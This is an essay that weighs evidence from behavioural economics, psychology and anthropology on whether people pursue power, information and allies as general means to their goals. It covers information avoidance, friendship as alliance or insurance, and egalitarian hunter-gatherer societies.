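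The 18.8% who paid to avoid deciding are harder to fit into Hobbes's picture of mankind. They gave up 4.7% of their endowment on average, about 8 pence. The experiment always offered one equal and one unequal division, and some people may not have wanted to be responsible for a stranger getting less. Gidseg found very few people who disliked power, but participants in that game could avoid power by spending nothing, so a mild dislike would probably have been hard to tell from indifference.

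People sometimes pay more than a few cents to avoid a decision. Gidseg describes a 2006 experiment by Dana and colleagues in which participants could either split $10 with another person or leave with $9, in which case the other person got nothing. Far fewer left when the other person would never find out about the split. Many were therefore probably paying to avoid being seen making the decision, and perhaps to avoid disappointing someone.

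People can be reluctant in this way and still want power as a means to other things. Deciding for others takes time and invites blame, and a person who can already run their own life may gain little from it. Such reluctance also follows from Hobbes's argument that a strong state could free people from the need to outdo their neighbours. If he was right, people who trust the law to protect what they have should be the most willing to let somebody else be in charge.

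## Do people always want to know more?

Many people turn down useful information even when it is free, and others pay for information they can't use. In theory, people with different aims might want knowledge more reliably than money or power, because free information seems to lack their drawbacks. Money takes effort to earn, and power brings responsibility that some people pay to avoid, but a person can ignore information they don't like.

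### Why free information should help

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that people who choose what they judge to be best never do worse, on average, by looking at free evidence first. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) credits earlier versions of the argument to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who never published his, and to Janina Hosiasson, who published hers in 1931. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed that if one source of information is just a noisier version of another, nobody has a reason to prefer the noisier one, whatever they want and whatever decision they face.

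Suppose that a person must choose an act *a*, and that its worth *u*(*a*, *s*) depends on some unknown fact *s*. Choosing now is worth

maxₐ Σₛ *P*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*).

If the person first learns a piece of evidence *e* and then chooses, the result is worth, on average,

Σₑ *P*(*e*) × maxₐ Σₛ *P*(*s* | *e*) × *u*(*a*, *s*),

where *P*(*s* | *e*) is the probability of *s* given that evidence. The second amount can't be smaller, because the person could always ignore the evidence and do what they would have done anyway, which earns exactly the first amount. It is larger if some possible evidence would lead them to a better choice. The difference between the two is the value of the information.

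Suppose a woman has a 30% chance of an illness. On her own scale of losses, treatment is a loss of 4 and untreated illness is a loss of 10. Without a test, she would lose 4 for certain by getting treatment and 3 on average by doing nothing, so she does nothing. With a free test, she gets treatment only if she is ill, and her average loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The test is worth 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 to her.

The test would be worth most, 2.4, if her risk were 40%, because treatment and doing nothing would then look equally good to her. At a risk of 90%, she would get treatment without the test, so it would be worth 0.4, because there would be only a one in ten chance that it would spare her unnecessary treatment.

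Now suppose that a bad result would fill her with dread, while a good result would leave her feeling as she does today. If the dread makes her worse off by more than 6, her average loss from it is more than 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, and she is right to refuse the test.

But fear of the illness isn't enough to justify refusing the test. Good news usually brings relief, and if her worry were proportional to her risk, the 30% chance of more worry and the 70% chance of relief would cancel out. She should then take the test however frightened she is. She has a reason to refuse only if being certain she is ill would worry her disproportionately more than a 30% risk does, or if not knowing lets her think she is safer than she is.

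### When ignorance makes sense

Good's proof assumes that the information takes no money, time or effort to get or think about, and that the person draws the right conclusions from it and acts on them. It also assumes that getting the information changes neither the facts nor how other people behave, and that knowing something is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so it matters only through the choices it affects.

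Philosophers disagree about how much the theorem establishes. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its general conclusion clearly false and looks for the problem in the proof's assumptions. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false and that better advice is to make your actions depend on the answer to a question. On their view, gathering information first is rational only when it is a way of doing this. The woman's test qualifies because she would have the treatment if she were ill and not otherwise.

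Bostrom expected intelligent agents to value many kinds of information as a means to their goals, but he listed exceptions. An agent may have a final goal that includes not knowing certain things, like a reader who wants a detective novel to surprise them. Others may be able to see what an agent knows and treat it differently as a result. A person who takes a genetic test, for example, might have to tell an insurer the result. Ignorance can also help an agent make a commitment that others will believe. Learning takes time and effort, and an agent with reliable expert advice may not need to know much itself. Bostrom's example of an agent that stops needing to think is the sea squirt. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

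Bostrom thought all these reasons often apply to people. A person who turns down information may therefore be planning well. Avoiding information is evidence against the instrumental convergence thesis only when the information would help and the person has no such reason to avoid it.

### Medical tests

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder whose symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50. Patients lose control of their movements, gradually lose their mental abilities, and die about 20 years after the first symptoms. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Since 1993 a blood test has been able to show with certainty whether someone has inherited it. Doctors have no cure, but the result would help people decide whether to have children, how long to study and when to retire.

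*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, draws on a study of 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk of Huntington's disease and had not taken the genetic test for it when they joined. Over the next ten years about 7% took the test, and only about 5% did so before they had any symptoms. The laboratory charged $200 to $300, and the consultations that most centres required could double the price. Some people may also have worried about insurers, since many who took the test paid for it themselves, probably to keep the result private.

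Cost and privacy can't explain what the untested people believed. Those in whom the study's doctors saw unmistakable signs of the disease put their chance of having the gene at 52% on average, and 11% of them said they had no chance of having it. The doctors didn't tell people what they had seen, so some patients may have missed the signs. But untested people also lived as if they were healthy. People who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who were sure they didn't. Those who were unsure should have fallen in between, but they retired at the same rate as those who were sure they were healthy.

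People were also more likely to take the test as their risk rose, which simple dread does not easily explain. In the example above, a dread of 0.5 would be enough to stop the woman from taking the test at a risk of 90%, but at a risk of 30% it would take a dread of more than 6. The threshold is lower at 90% because the test is less useful to her and bad news is more likely.

Oster and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which untested people can believe what they like, and enjoy looking forward to a healthy life, but have to act on those beliefs. Good health is worth 1 to them. Let *p* be a person's real risk, *δ* the weight they put on the pleasure of expecting good health, and *Ω* the loss from living as if healthy and then falling ill. For someone who believes they are healthy, the test is worth

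*p*(*Ω* − *δ*),

minus the cost of taking it. If *δ* is at least as large as *Ω*, they never take it. If *Ω* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.4, the test is worth 0.05 at a risk of 50% and 0.075 at a risk of 75%. Someone who thinks the trouble of taking it costs 0.06 will therefore wait until symptoms raise their risk. In this model people who refuse the test are not making a mistake, because the pleasure of hoping is one of the things they want.

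Many people take the test only after they notice symptoms, when they hardly need it. In another group of patients, 75% of those who noticed symptoms before being tested went on to take the test. It may have helped some of them get treatment, but by then they had probably already made many of the decisions it could have improved. Someone who wanted the result only for planning would have taken the test years earlier.

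People seem more likely to seek information when it is useful. Oster and colleagues cite studies in which about 60% of people with a family history of breast or ovarian cancer, and about 40% of those with a family history of colon cancer, took a genetic test. Doctors can do much more to prevent or treat those cancers than Huntington's disease.

Ganguly and Tasoff (2016), in *Fantasy and Dread*, took blood from 194 young adults, mostly students, and offered to test it for two strains of herpes, HSV-1 and the more feared HSV-2. Some gave up $10 to avoid the test, 6.7% for HSV-1 and 11.9% for HSV-2. At least twice as many gave up $10 to be tested, 22.7% for HSV-1 and 25.3% for HSV-2.

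Even this small number of avoiders may overstate how many people didn't want to know. Of the 25 people who paid to avoid a test, 15 said in a later questionnaire that they would like to know whether they had the virus. Of the ten who said they wouldn't, nine gave the stress of a bad result as a reason, and five were worried that other people would find out. So only about 5% of the participants both paid to avoid a test and said they didn't want to know.

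### Checking savings when the news is good

Investors can check the value of their savings in a minute or so, and Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) found in *The ostrich effect* that they do so more often when share prices have been rising. In Sweden, where workers invest part of their state pension themselves, about 1% more people checked their accounts without trading when the market was an extra 1% above its average for the previous four days. At the American investment firm Vanguard, the same increase went with 18,000 to 23,000 more logins a day, against an average of about 417,000.

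People who check their accounts only to decide whether to trade should be about as interested in a fall as in a rise. Investors might check more in rising markets because newspapers cover those markets more, although Karlsson and colleagues knew of no evidence that newspapers do so. People might also log in to buy shares. But in the Swedish data, the number of people checking their accounts rose and fell with the market even after controlling for trades, while the number of trades hardly did after controlling for account checks.

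Karlsson and colleagues propose that looking makes people feel news more strongly but also helps them get used to it. Suppose an investor hears that the market has fallen and expects to have lost 10. If she checks her portfolio, the loss feels 1.5 times as bad, like a loss of 15, but she adjusts at once and feels nothing more later. If she doesn't check, she feels a loss of 10 now and another 2 later, because she hasn't fully adjusted. The total is 12, so she feels better not looking. After a gain of 10, she enjoys 15 if she looks and 12 if she doesn't, so she looks.

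Later research on individual Vanguard accounts supports this explanation. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2016) found that logins fell by 9.5% after the market declined. Investors also log in much more often than they trade, which suggests that looking itself is pleasant or unpleasant. According to a Carnegie Mellon University summary, people who held only bonds were much more likely to log in when shares were down. They may have expected good news, since bonds often do well when shares do badly. After extreme market falls, however, shareholders did log in, partly to look for opportunities to trade. How investors expect to feel seems to be decisive mainly when they have little to gain by looking.

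Not looking may even help some investors. According to Columbia Business School's account of the research, those who look away are less likely to trade after a fall, which can keep them from overreacting to it. Good's theorem assumes that people act sensibly on what they learn. But investors who know they sell in a panic have a reason to avoid checking their accounts, much as people who overspend have a reason to label some of their money as rent.

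### Things people would rather find out later

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, in *Cassandra's Regret*, asked representative samples of about 1,000 adults each in Germany and Spain whether they would want to know ten things. The table shows the percentage of Germans who said no.

| Question | Would not want to know |
|---|---|
| What your partner will die of | 90% |
| When your partner will die | 90% |
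| When you will die | 88% |
| What you will die of | 87% |
| Whether your new marriage will end in divorce | 87% |
| The result of a football match you are watching on a recording | 77% |
| What you are getting for Christmas | 60% |
| Whether there is life after death | 57% |
| Whether a sapphire you bought is genuine | 49% |
| The sex of your unborn child | 40% |

The Spanish answers were similar. In each country, only about 1% of people wanted to know all ten things.

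Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero think people choose not to know about bad events because they expect to regret having asked, and about pleasant ones because they want to keep the surprise and suspense. People's answers fit this distinction. Germans who didn't want to know when their partner would die usually didn't want to know the cause either, and tended to give the same answers about their own death. Answers about the pleasant events were only weakly related to each other, so whether someone likes to be surprised at Christmas doesn't help much in predicting whether they want to know the sex of their child.

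Only the first five questions matter for planning. Knowing the date of one's death would help a great deal with deciding how much to save and when to retire, and it would remove one of the main reasons for precautionary saving, but about nine in ten people would still refuse to know. Nobody can offer such knowledge, and people may find it easier to refuse an imaginary forecast than a real one. However, Oster and colleagues note that interest in genetic tests is usually much higher when researchers ask about a hypothetical test than when people can take a real one, so hypothetical answers could also understate how many people would refuse.

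Some of the other refusals are sensible. Learning the final score in advance would only spoil the match for a football fan. The sapphire test costs €50 and the stone can't be returned, so a buyer who likes how it looks and means to keep it would be paying for information that wouldn't change what they do. These refusals are examples of Bostrom's exceptions, so they aren't evidence against the usefulness of knowledge.

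### Not asking who gets hurt

People may also avoid knowledge because it would change what they do. In a 2007 experiment, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let people choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. One option also gave a stranger $5 and the other gave them $1, but the chooser couldn't see which was which. They could click a button to find out for free. Many people didn't click, and fewer behaved fairly than in a group that saw the stranger's payoffs from the start. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind version, which makes it unlikely that people were only trying to look good to the experimenters.

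*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues, combines 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments on whether people choose to learn how their decisions affect others. It reports that 40% of people chose not to find out, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people had this choice than when they were simply given the information.

Someone who would take the $6 in any case has no use for the information, so ignoring it is consistent with Good's theorem. Others may not have bothered to click. But the fall in altruism suggests that some people would have given up a dollar if they had known that it would help the stranger. They seem to have avoided the information because it would have changed their choice, which is the property that makes information valuable in Good's theorem. Vu and colleagues think that people use ignorance as an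 excuse to be selfish and still think well of themselves. Seeing oneself as a decent person is then a final goal, and it is easier to achieve by not asking.

### Paying for useless news

People also do the opposite and pay for information that can't help them. Ganguly and Tasoff gave 194 people two envelopes each, one with a 10% chance of containing $10 and the other with a 10% chance of containing $100. Claremont Graduate University's *CGU study finds that college students will pay to avoid STD testing* (2014) explains that everyone would open the envelopes about 30 minutes later and had to stay in the laboratory until then, so knowing earlier was useless. Still, 17.5% of participants gave up 50 cents to open the $10 envelope at once, and 42.8% did so for the $100 envelope.

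Other participants gave up 50 cents to keep an envelope closed until the end, 35.6% for the smaller prize and 24.7% for the larger one, perhaps because they enjoyed the suspense. In total, about half of the participants paid to control when they heard about the small prize, and about two-thirds did so for the large one, although nobody could have used the news. The amounts were tiny, but a person who wanted knowledge only as a means to something else would have paid nothing.

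Monkeys also seek information they can't use. In a 2009 experiment by the neuroscientists Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka, thirsty monkeys learned to choose a symbol that led to a signal of whether they would get a large or a small drink. They would have found out seconds later anyway, and they couldn't change the amount. In a 2015 study by Bromberg-Martin and two other neuroscientists, monkeys gave up some of their water for advance news of this kind.

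Some people, then, want knowledge partly for its own sake, since they will sacrifice something for knowledge that is useless to them. Some people do the same for money and power, but knowledge is unusual because many people will also give something up to avoid it. Information changes what a person believes, and beliefs can be pleasant or painful whether or not anyone acts on them, so people may refuse information because it would make them sad.

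Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues divide the demand for information into three motives, which are its usefulness, curiosity and the wish to dwell on beliefs one feels good about. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only usefulness, which gives everyone a reason to want the facts that bear on their own plans. The other two motives can make people seek information or avoid it. They lead people to pay for early news of a lottery prize, and lead people at risk of Huntington's disease to put off the test during the years when it could help them most.

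## Are friends sought as allies?

Allies are useful for almost any goal because they can provide nursing, food or support when a broken leg, a failed harvest or a feud with a neighbour could otherwise stop a person's plans. Hobbes counted friends as a form of power for much the same reason. Unlike money, allies have aims of their own and can refuse to help.

People join forces against others even in small communities with little wealth. Mouginot, Garfield and Glowacki (2026), in *Coalitions matter for both men and women*, held group interviews in three farming communities in southwest Ethiopia. Both men and women described working together to get resources before other people did and to oppose others directly. The researchers then interviewed 142 members of one community, the Kwegu. Women were as likely as men to report joining forces in personal disagreements, in decisions affecting the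 community and in getting the opposite sex to go to work. But men preferred more partners and partners of high status, while women cared more about choosing other women, relatives and members of their own clan and age group. These answers show that people use allies for several purposes, but not that they choose their friends with those purposes in mind.

### Help when it is hardest to get

Banks prefer to lend to people who don't need the money, because someone desperate for a loan is the least likely to repay it. Tooby and Cosmides (1996) argued in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox* that our hunter-gatherer ancestors faced the same problem when deciding whom to help. Someone who was ill, injured or under attack needed help most, but might die or never be able to return it. A companion who considered only the help they were likely to get in return would hold out a branch to a drowning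 man, since that takes little effort and he will soon be well, but would not spend months nursing someone with a dangerous disease.

Tooby and Cosmides thought the solution was to become irreplaceable to someone. Suppose two of a hunter's companions fall ill, and nursing either back to health would take effort worth 3 to him. One is a good forager whose help is worth 10 to him, but he could get 9 of that from other people if she died. The other is the only person in camp who speaks the neighbours' language. Her help is worth 6, and he could get only 1 of that elsewhere. He would lose 1 if the forager died and 5 if the interpreter died, so he should nurse only the interpreter, although the forager gives him more.

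If this problem shaped human psychology, people should want others to value them for something unusual, seek out groups that lack what they can offer, and resent newcomers who offer the same thing. Tooby and Cosmides thought social life was full of such behaviour, but knew of no experiments that tested for it.

They also argued that a small initial liking could grow into a deep attachment. A person who finds you irreplaceable has a strong interest in keeping you alive, which makes them valuable to you and gives you an interest in keeping them alive. It is hard to know who is committed, because fair-weather friends behave much like true ones until something goes wrong. Tooby and Cosmides suggested that people in safe modern societies may feel lonely despite having many friends because no crisis has shown them which ones would help.

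The banker's paradox makes the test of interchangeability harder to apply to friends than to money. Most people would be appalled by an offer to swap their best friend for a stranger who seemed equally helpful. But a stranger with no particular stake in them would be less useful in a crisis, so even someone who valued friends only for their help might refuse.

### Whose side will a friend take?

DeScioli and Kurzban (2009), in *The Alliance Hypothesis for Human Friendship*, proposed that friendship evolved partly to provide supporters in disputes. They argued that the side with more supporters usually wins human conflicts, from family arguments to violent attacks, so people benefit from having allies. People have to build this network before a dispute begins, as DeScioli explained in the University of Pennsylvania's *Research Suggests Friendships Are Built on Alliances*, much as they build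 up precautionary savings before they need them.

Alliances differ from ordinary exchange because they involve at least three people. In one simple game, three players each pick one of the others. If two players pick each other, they get ½ each and the third loses 1. Otherwise everyone gets 0. Two people who trade favours can both gain without harming anyone, but in this game a player can't help one person without hurting another. Someone who has exchanged favours with both sides of a quarrel can't repay both by taking sides.

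The alliance hypothesis therefore predicts that if two friends give you equal benefits, you will feel closer to the one who ranks you higher among their own friends. Suppose a friend has ten friends, including you, and in any dispute between two of them sides with the one they rank higher. If they rank you first, they will support you against any of the other nine. If they rank you fifth, they will support you against five of them and oppose you in a dispute with the other four. Simple exchange gives you no reason to care about this ranking, because all that matters is how much they give you and what you give up in return.

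DeScioli and Kurzban tested this by asking people to rank their ten closest friends, excluding relatives and romantic partners. Participants also estimated where each friend would rank them and rated each friend on benefits received, similarity and other qualities. The table shows the average correlation between a friend's place in the participant's ranking and three of these measures.

| Sample | People | Friend's estimated ranking of the participant | Benefits received | Similarity |
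|---|---|---|---|---|
| University students | 54 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| People in a Philadelphia park | 49 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Online participants | 182 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

When DeScioli and Kurzban controlled for the other measures, the strongest predictor of how participants ranked a friend was still how highly they thought that friend ranked them. An increase of one standard deviation in this estimate multiplied the odds that the participant would rank that friend higher by 5.4, 2.2 and 3.4 in the three samples. The same increase in benefits multiplied the odds by between 1.6 and 1.8, so these results don't rule out exchange as part of friendship.

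Participants also divided 100 points among their ten friends by closeness. They gave nearly a quarter to their best friend, but spread the points more evenly when they imagined that their friends would see the result. This makes sense if an ally who learns that they rank seventh might become less loyal, though people may also want to avoid hurting feelings.

Nobody asked the friends how they ranked the participants, and people may assume that those they like best also like them best. That assumption would produce the same correlations even if people cared nothing about being ranked highly. *Best Friends* (DeScioli, Kurzban and colleagues, 2011) avoided this problem by using about 11 million profiles from MySpace, a social network where users publicly ranked their top friends. When a user's first and second friends had ranked that user differently, 69% of users had put first the friend who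 ranked them higher. For first and eighth friends, the figure was 89%. By comparison, 56% had put first whichever of their top two friends lived nearer.

MySpace users hardly cared whether a friend was popular. Liben-Nowell, Knipe and Coalson found the same in *Indifferent Attachment*, using the same data. This is a little surprising if people want powerful allies, since someone with many supporters should be more likely to win a conflict. DeScioli and Kurzban expected the wish to join the stronger side to compete with the wish for loyal friends. Loyalty seems to have mattered far more on MySpace, although popularity on a website is a poor measure of power.

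The MySpace rankings are better evidence than the surveys that friends rank each other similarly, but weaker evidence of why they do. Users often asked their friends for a higher place, and some probably returned a high ranking out of politeness. The profiles also contained no information about benefits, so the rankings may match because friends who ranked someone highly also helped that person more.

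### Experiments on loyalty

*Which Side Are You On?* (Barakzai, 2019) tested whether people care more about what a friend gives them or how they rank among that friend's friends. In one experiment, 102 people imagined that a friend was giving away raffle tickets. Some read that they had received three tickets and another friend one, while the rest read that they had received four and the other friend six. The second group got more tickets but liked the giver less, rating the friendship 5.05 out of 7 compared with 5.73 in the first group, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. The stakes were imaginary and one raffle ticket is a small loss, but someone who cared only about what they received should have preferred four.

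In another of Barakzai's experiments, 202 people imagined that a friend had made an excuse not to lend them a trailer. On a 7-point scale, they were much more upset if the friend then lent it to another friend (5.44 on average) than if the friend lent it to nobody (2.00). Some of this anger may have come from discovering that the excuse was false. But people were less upset (3.94) when the friend lent it to a parent, who is not a rival for the friend's loyalty in the way another friend is, even though this showed just as clearly that the excuse was false.

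People also expect friends to take their side in quarrels. Shaw, DeScioli and colleagues (2017), in *Whoever is not with me is against me*, found in three studies that people felt as negatively about a friend who stayed neutral in their dispute as about one who openly opposed them. Neutrality bothered them most when a close friend wouldn't take their side against a more distant one. Krems and colleagues (2023), in *Sometimes we want vicious friends*, reported that people want their friends to be vicious to their enemies. But *Standing on principle* (2026) reports that people excuse a friend who doesn't support them if the friend acted on their own moral principles, but not if the friend had other motives.

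These findings fit the alliance hypothesis, but so far they don't rule out its rivals. Barakzai notes that Tooby and Cosmides's account makes similar predictions in the ticket and trailer experiments, since someone who prefers another friend probably doesn't find you irreplaceable. Exchange might also explain the ticket result if people look further ahead, because a friend who favours someone else now may have less to give you later.

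Dale and Lewis (2026), in *Friendship and the architecture of alliance detection*, argue that studying the benefits people get or want from friends is unlikely to show whether friends are sought as allies, because the alliance and exchange theories predict much the same benefits. They propose looking at how people combine different kinds of evidence about a friend. If friends are allies, people should treat generosity as a clue to whose side a friend would take, and largely ignore it once they have seen the friend take sides. If friends are exchange partners, generosity should still count after that. This would be a fairer test than comparing the alliance hypothesis with the simplest kind of exchange.

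### Friends as insurance

Many societies have formal partnerships for getting help in hard times. The Ju/'hoansi, who traditionally lived by hunting and gathering in the Kalahari Desert, practise *hxaro*, a system of gifts and mutual aid between friends. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner, who studied it in the 1970s, found that people kept partners in distant places and could stay with them when food was scarce at home. The gifts were often small things such as beads, so they mattered mainly as a way to maintain the partnership.

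The Maasai, herders in Kenya and Tanzania, call a similar relationship *osotua*, from the word for an umbilical cord. The John Templeton Foundation, which has supported research on human generosity, describes it as an obligation based on need instead of debt. Partners should ask only when they are in real need, and the other should give if they can. The psychologist Douglas Kenrick writes for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that the Maasai consider it crude even to mention debt or repayment to such a partner. PsyPost's *Beyond transactions* describes comparable customs in Fiji and among the Ik of Uganda.

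Suppose two herders each have an independent 10% chance of losing their cattle in any year. When one is ruined, the other still has cattle nine times out of ten. Each can get this protection without owning more animals, by being willing to give some away. The partnership gives no protection against a drought that ruins both at once, so it helps to have partners who live far away or face different dangers. In a 2011 simulation of Maasai herding, Athena Aktipis, Lee Cronk and Rolando de Aguiar found that herds survived longer when owners followed the *osotua* rules than when they exchanged nothing.

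If a partnership serves as insurance, requiring repayment would be a poor rule. A lucky herder might help a partner for thirty years and never need anything back, just as most people who insure their houses never have a fire. The herder has still gained, because help was available if needed. This could explain why friends don't keep accounts, even if such partnerships exist because they are useful.

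For *Social Networks and Cooperation in Hunter-Gatherers* (2012), Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues privately asked 205 Hadza in Tanzania whom they would like to live with in their next camp and to whom they would give honey. The Hadza preferred relatives but also named many people who weren't related to them. They were far more likely to name someone who had named them. This supports the MySpace finding, and because the answers were private, public politeness can't explain the pattern here. The Hadza also more often named people who were taller or had more body fat. Apicella and colleagues suggest that being fit makes someone more useful for getting food.

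Hadza who gave generously in a group game were no more popular as companions than others, although generous people tended to choose each other. If the Hadza simply wanted the most helpful allies, everyone should have preferred generous people. Generosity may have mattered less because many foragers have to share food whether they are generous or not. The game also measured gifts to a whole camp, which matter less to a person than an ally's direct help.

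The anthropologist Daniel Hruschka looked at records of friendship in 60 societies, including hunter-gatherers and farmers. He found large differences in how friendships form and work, but said they are all defined by how friends help each other (*Anthropologist examines friendship across cultures*, Arizona State University, 2011). Help is easier for a visiting anthropologist to record than affection, so the records may exaggerate its importance. Still, it would be odd for material help to be so widespread if friendship were only about enjoying someone's company.

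### Why friends dislike being treated as useful

Hruschka also found that close friends avoid keeping track of favours, and experiments by the psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills support this. Clark and Mills distinguished exchange relationships, in which people expect repayment, from communal relationships, in which people give according to need. In DeScioli and Kurzban's summary of the results, people who wanted an exchange relationship preferred partners who returned favours, while people who wanted a communal one preferred partners who didn't. When pairs worked on a task for a shared reward, strangers typically used different-coloured pens to show who had done what, but friends mostly didn't.

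In Kenrick's example, a colleague who fetches you a sandwich will happily take $5.50 for it, but someone you are dating would be hurt by the offer. Repaying the exact amount suggests that you want to owe them nothing, and perhaps that you don't expect to be around to return the favour later.

If people want friends because friends are useful, it is puzzling that they object to being befriended for their own usefulness. A friend, unlike a hammer or a savings account, can predict what you will do once they stop being useful to you. The economist Robert Frank offered one answer in *Passions within Reason* (1988), arguing that sincere emotions let people make commitments that self-interest alone would lead them to break.

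Suppose that someone would lose 10 units of well-being by nursing a sick friend and gain 6 from the friend's future help. A purely calculating ally would leave, so everyone who knows this will avoid relying on that ally, who will then have nobody to call on. Someone else might feel so bad about deserting a friend that it would be like losing 8 units. This person would stay, because staying means a net loss of 4 and leaving means a loss of 8. They do worse than the calculating ally in that crisis, but if others can recognise their attachment beforehand, they will attract better friends and get more help over a lifetime.

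The argument depends on people being able to recognize loyal friends. If anyone could fake devotion perfectly, fakers would get the same friends without making the sacrifices. Frank thought that feelings show in people's faces, voices and past behaviour in ways that are hard to fake. These signs need only be better than guesswork, as long as people can tell loyal friends from fakers often enough for loyalty to be an advantage.

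On this account, a person can want a friend for the friend's own sake and also benefit from having an ally, and the benefit depends on the desire being sincere. The person needn't be aware of this. In Brandeis University's *Social media study shows how we choose friends*, DeScioli said of friends who rank people highly that "you generally just feel closer to those people". Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *The evolutionary reasons behind who we choose as friends*, reports on research suggesting that people choose same-sex friends partly for traits that would have made them valuable partners in ancestral environments, whether or not those traits are useful today.

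People's desire for friends is good evidence that allies are useful for many different aims, but weaker evidence that people consciously seek them for that reason. Someone with savings, health insurance and a reliable police force should need fewer allies than a Maasai herder does, yet many people in rich countries have all three and still rank good relationships among their most important goals.

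## Why do some foraging societies prevent accumulation?

Some hunter-gatherers own very little and make an effort to stop each other from owning more. They are the strongest apparent counterexample to the claim that people everywhere pursue resources and power. How much they count against that claim depends on whether they don't want wealth, or want it but are stopped by their neighbours from having it.

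### Living without savings

The anthropologist James Woodburn divided hunter-gatherers into two types in a 1982 article, long extracts of which appear in P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies*. In immediate-return societies, people eat what they hunt or gather the same day or over the next few days. They don't store food, and their tools are simple, light and easy to replace. In delayed-return societies, people hold assets that yield a return on their work over months or years, such as boats, fish traps, beehives or stores of food. Nearly all farmers live in delayed-return societies, since crops take months to grow.

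Woodburn described six immediate-return societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of central Africa and the Ju/'hoansi (then called the !Kung). He reported that these societies systematically eliminate differences of wealth, power and status among adult men. He limited the claim to men because relations between men and women vary more.

In these societies, one man cannot easily control another. Wild food and water are open to everyone, so a person who dislikes how others treat them can go and live elsewhere. About 13% of Ju/'hoansi move permanently to a new camp each year, and another 35% divide their time equally between two or three camps. Men also own hunting weapons that can kill people. The Hadza worry that enemies might shoot them in their sleep or ambush them while they hunt alone, and nobody can guard against either attack.

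People also object to anyone who piles up possessions. Woodburn rejected the usual explanation, that nomads can't carry much, because the objections extend to beads, arrowheads and arrow poison, which weigh almost nothing. Among the Hadza, such things pass from person to person through gambling. In large camps men spend far more time gambling than getting food, and they stake knives, axes, pipes and metal-headed arrows. They never stake their bows or the plain arrows they use for small game, so a man who loses everything else can still feed and protect himself.

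Food circulates mainly because people ask for it. The anthropologist Nicolas Peterson pointed out in *Demand Sharing* (1993) that foragers have an ethic of generosity, yet much of their sharing happens because someone demands it, not because the owner offers. Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes, an anthropologist who works with the Hadza, explains in Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) that anyone with a big pile of food will soon have someone next to them saying they have a lot and should hand some over.

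Successful hunters face ridicule as well. In *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (1969), the anthropologist Richard Lee describes buying a huge ox as a Christmas present for about 150 Ju/'hoansi. For days, people told him that it was a bag of bones and that the feast would end in a fight. When they cut it open, the fat was two inches thick, and everyone except Lee laughed. A hunter named Tomazo explained that they treat each other the same way, because a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief and of others as his servants, and his pride may one day make him kill somebody. He said they ridicule the young man to "cool his heart and make him gentle."

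Ridicule is one of the milder sanctions. *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, Barclay and colleagues, 1993) collects evidence from many small societies that followers gossip about overbearing men, ignore their orders, abandon them, expel them and occasionally kill them. The Iliaura of Australia let another group's vengeance party take a man they found too quarrelsome and whose magic they thought powerful. The Yaruro of South America killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers together dominate anyone who tries to lead them by force.

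### Three explanations

People might own little for any of three reasons, each of which predicts different behaviour. Accumulating might not be worthwhile because they move often and can't store much. They might want wealth and power, but have neighbours who stop them. Or they might value other things, as monks do when they take a vow of poverty.

| People own little because | Do others need to restrain them? | What do they do in private? | What do they do when lasting wealth becomes available? |
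|---|---|---|---|
| accumulating doesn't pay | No | The same as in public | Accumulate it |
| others stop them | Yes, often | Keep more, or hide what they have | Accumulate it if they can escape others' demands |
| they value equality or don't want wealth | Seldom | Share equally | Go on sharing it, or refuse it |

More than one explanation can be true of the same society. For example, sharing on demand leaves people with little to gain from accumulating. If ten households split all their meat equally and a hunter brings home an extra 10 kilos, the hunter's household keeps one.

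### Does accumulating pay?

Hunting large animals is unreliable, and sharing meat insures hunters against bad luck, as *osotua* insures Maasai herders. Suppose that each hunter has a 10% chance of a kill on any day. A family that depends on one hunter has a 35% chance of getting no meat for ten days in a row. If six hunters share all their meat, and their luck is independent, the chance falls to about 0.2%. A family can't eat a whole giraffe before it spoils, so the hunter gives up little by sharing it. He also gains a claim on other people's future kills, much as *hxaro* partners build up claims on each other.

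Moving between camps makes sharing on demand more robust. In a computer simulation of foragers in an unpredictable environment, families survived if they shared on demand and moved between camps according to how much food they were getting. Families that didn't share died out, and so did families that stayed in one place. The sharers managed without punishing free riders, and could support many people who produced little, including children and the old. The simulation doesn't show whether a strategy its designers left out, such as drying meat, would have worked better.

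Evidence from real camps also suggests that movement affects how people share. Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016) compared camps of the Agta, foragers in the Philippines, in *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, using records of what people gave each other and two experimental games. In camps whose membership changed little, people tended to give to those who gave to them. In less stable camps, sharing depended more on people demanding a share. This makes sense because someone who may soon leave is less likely to return what they are given.

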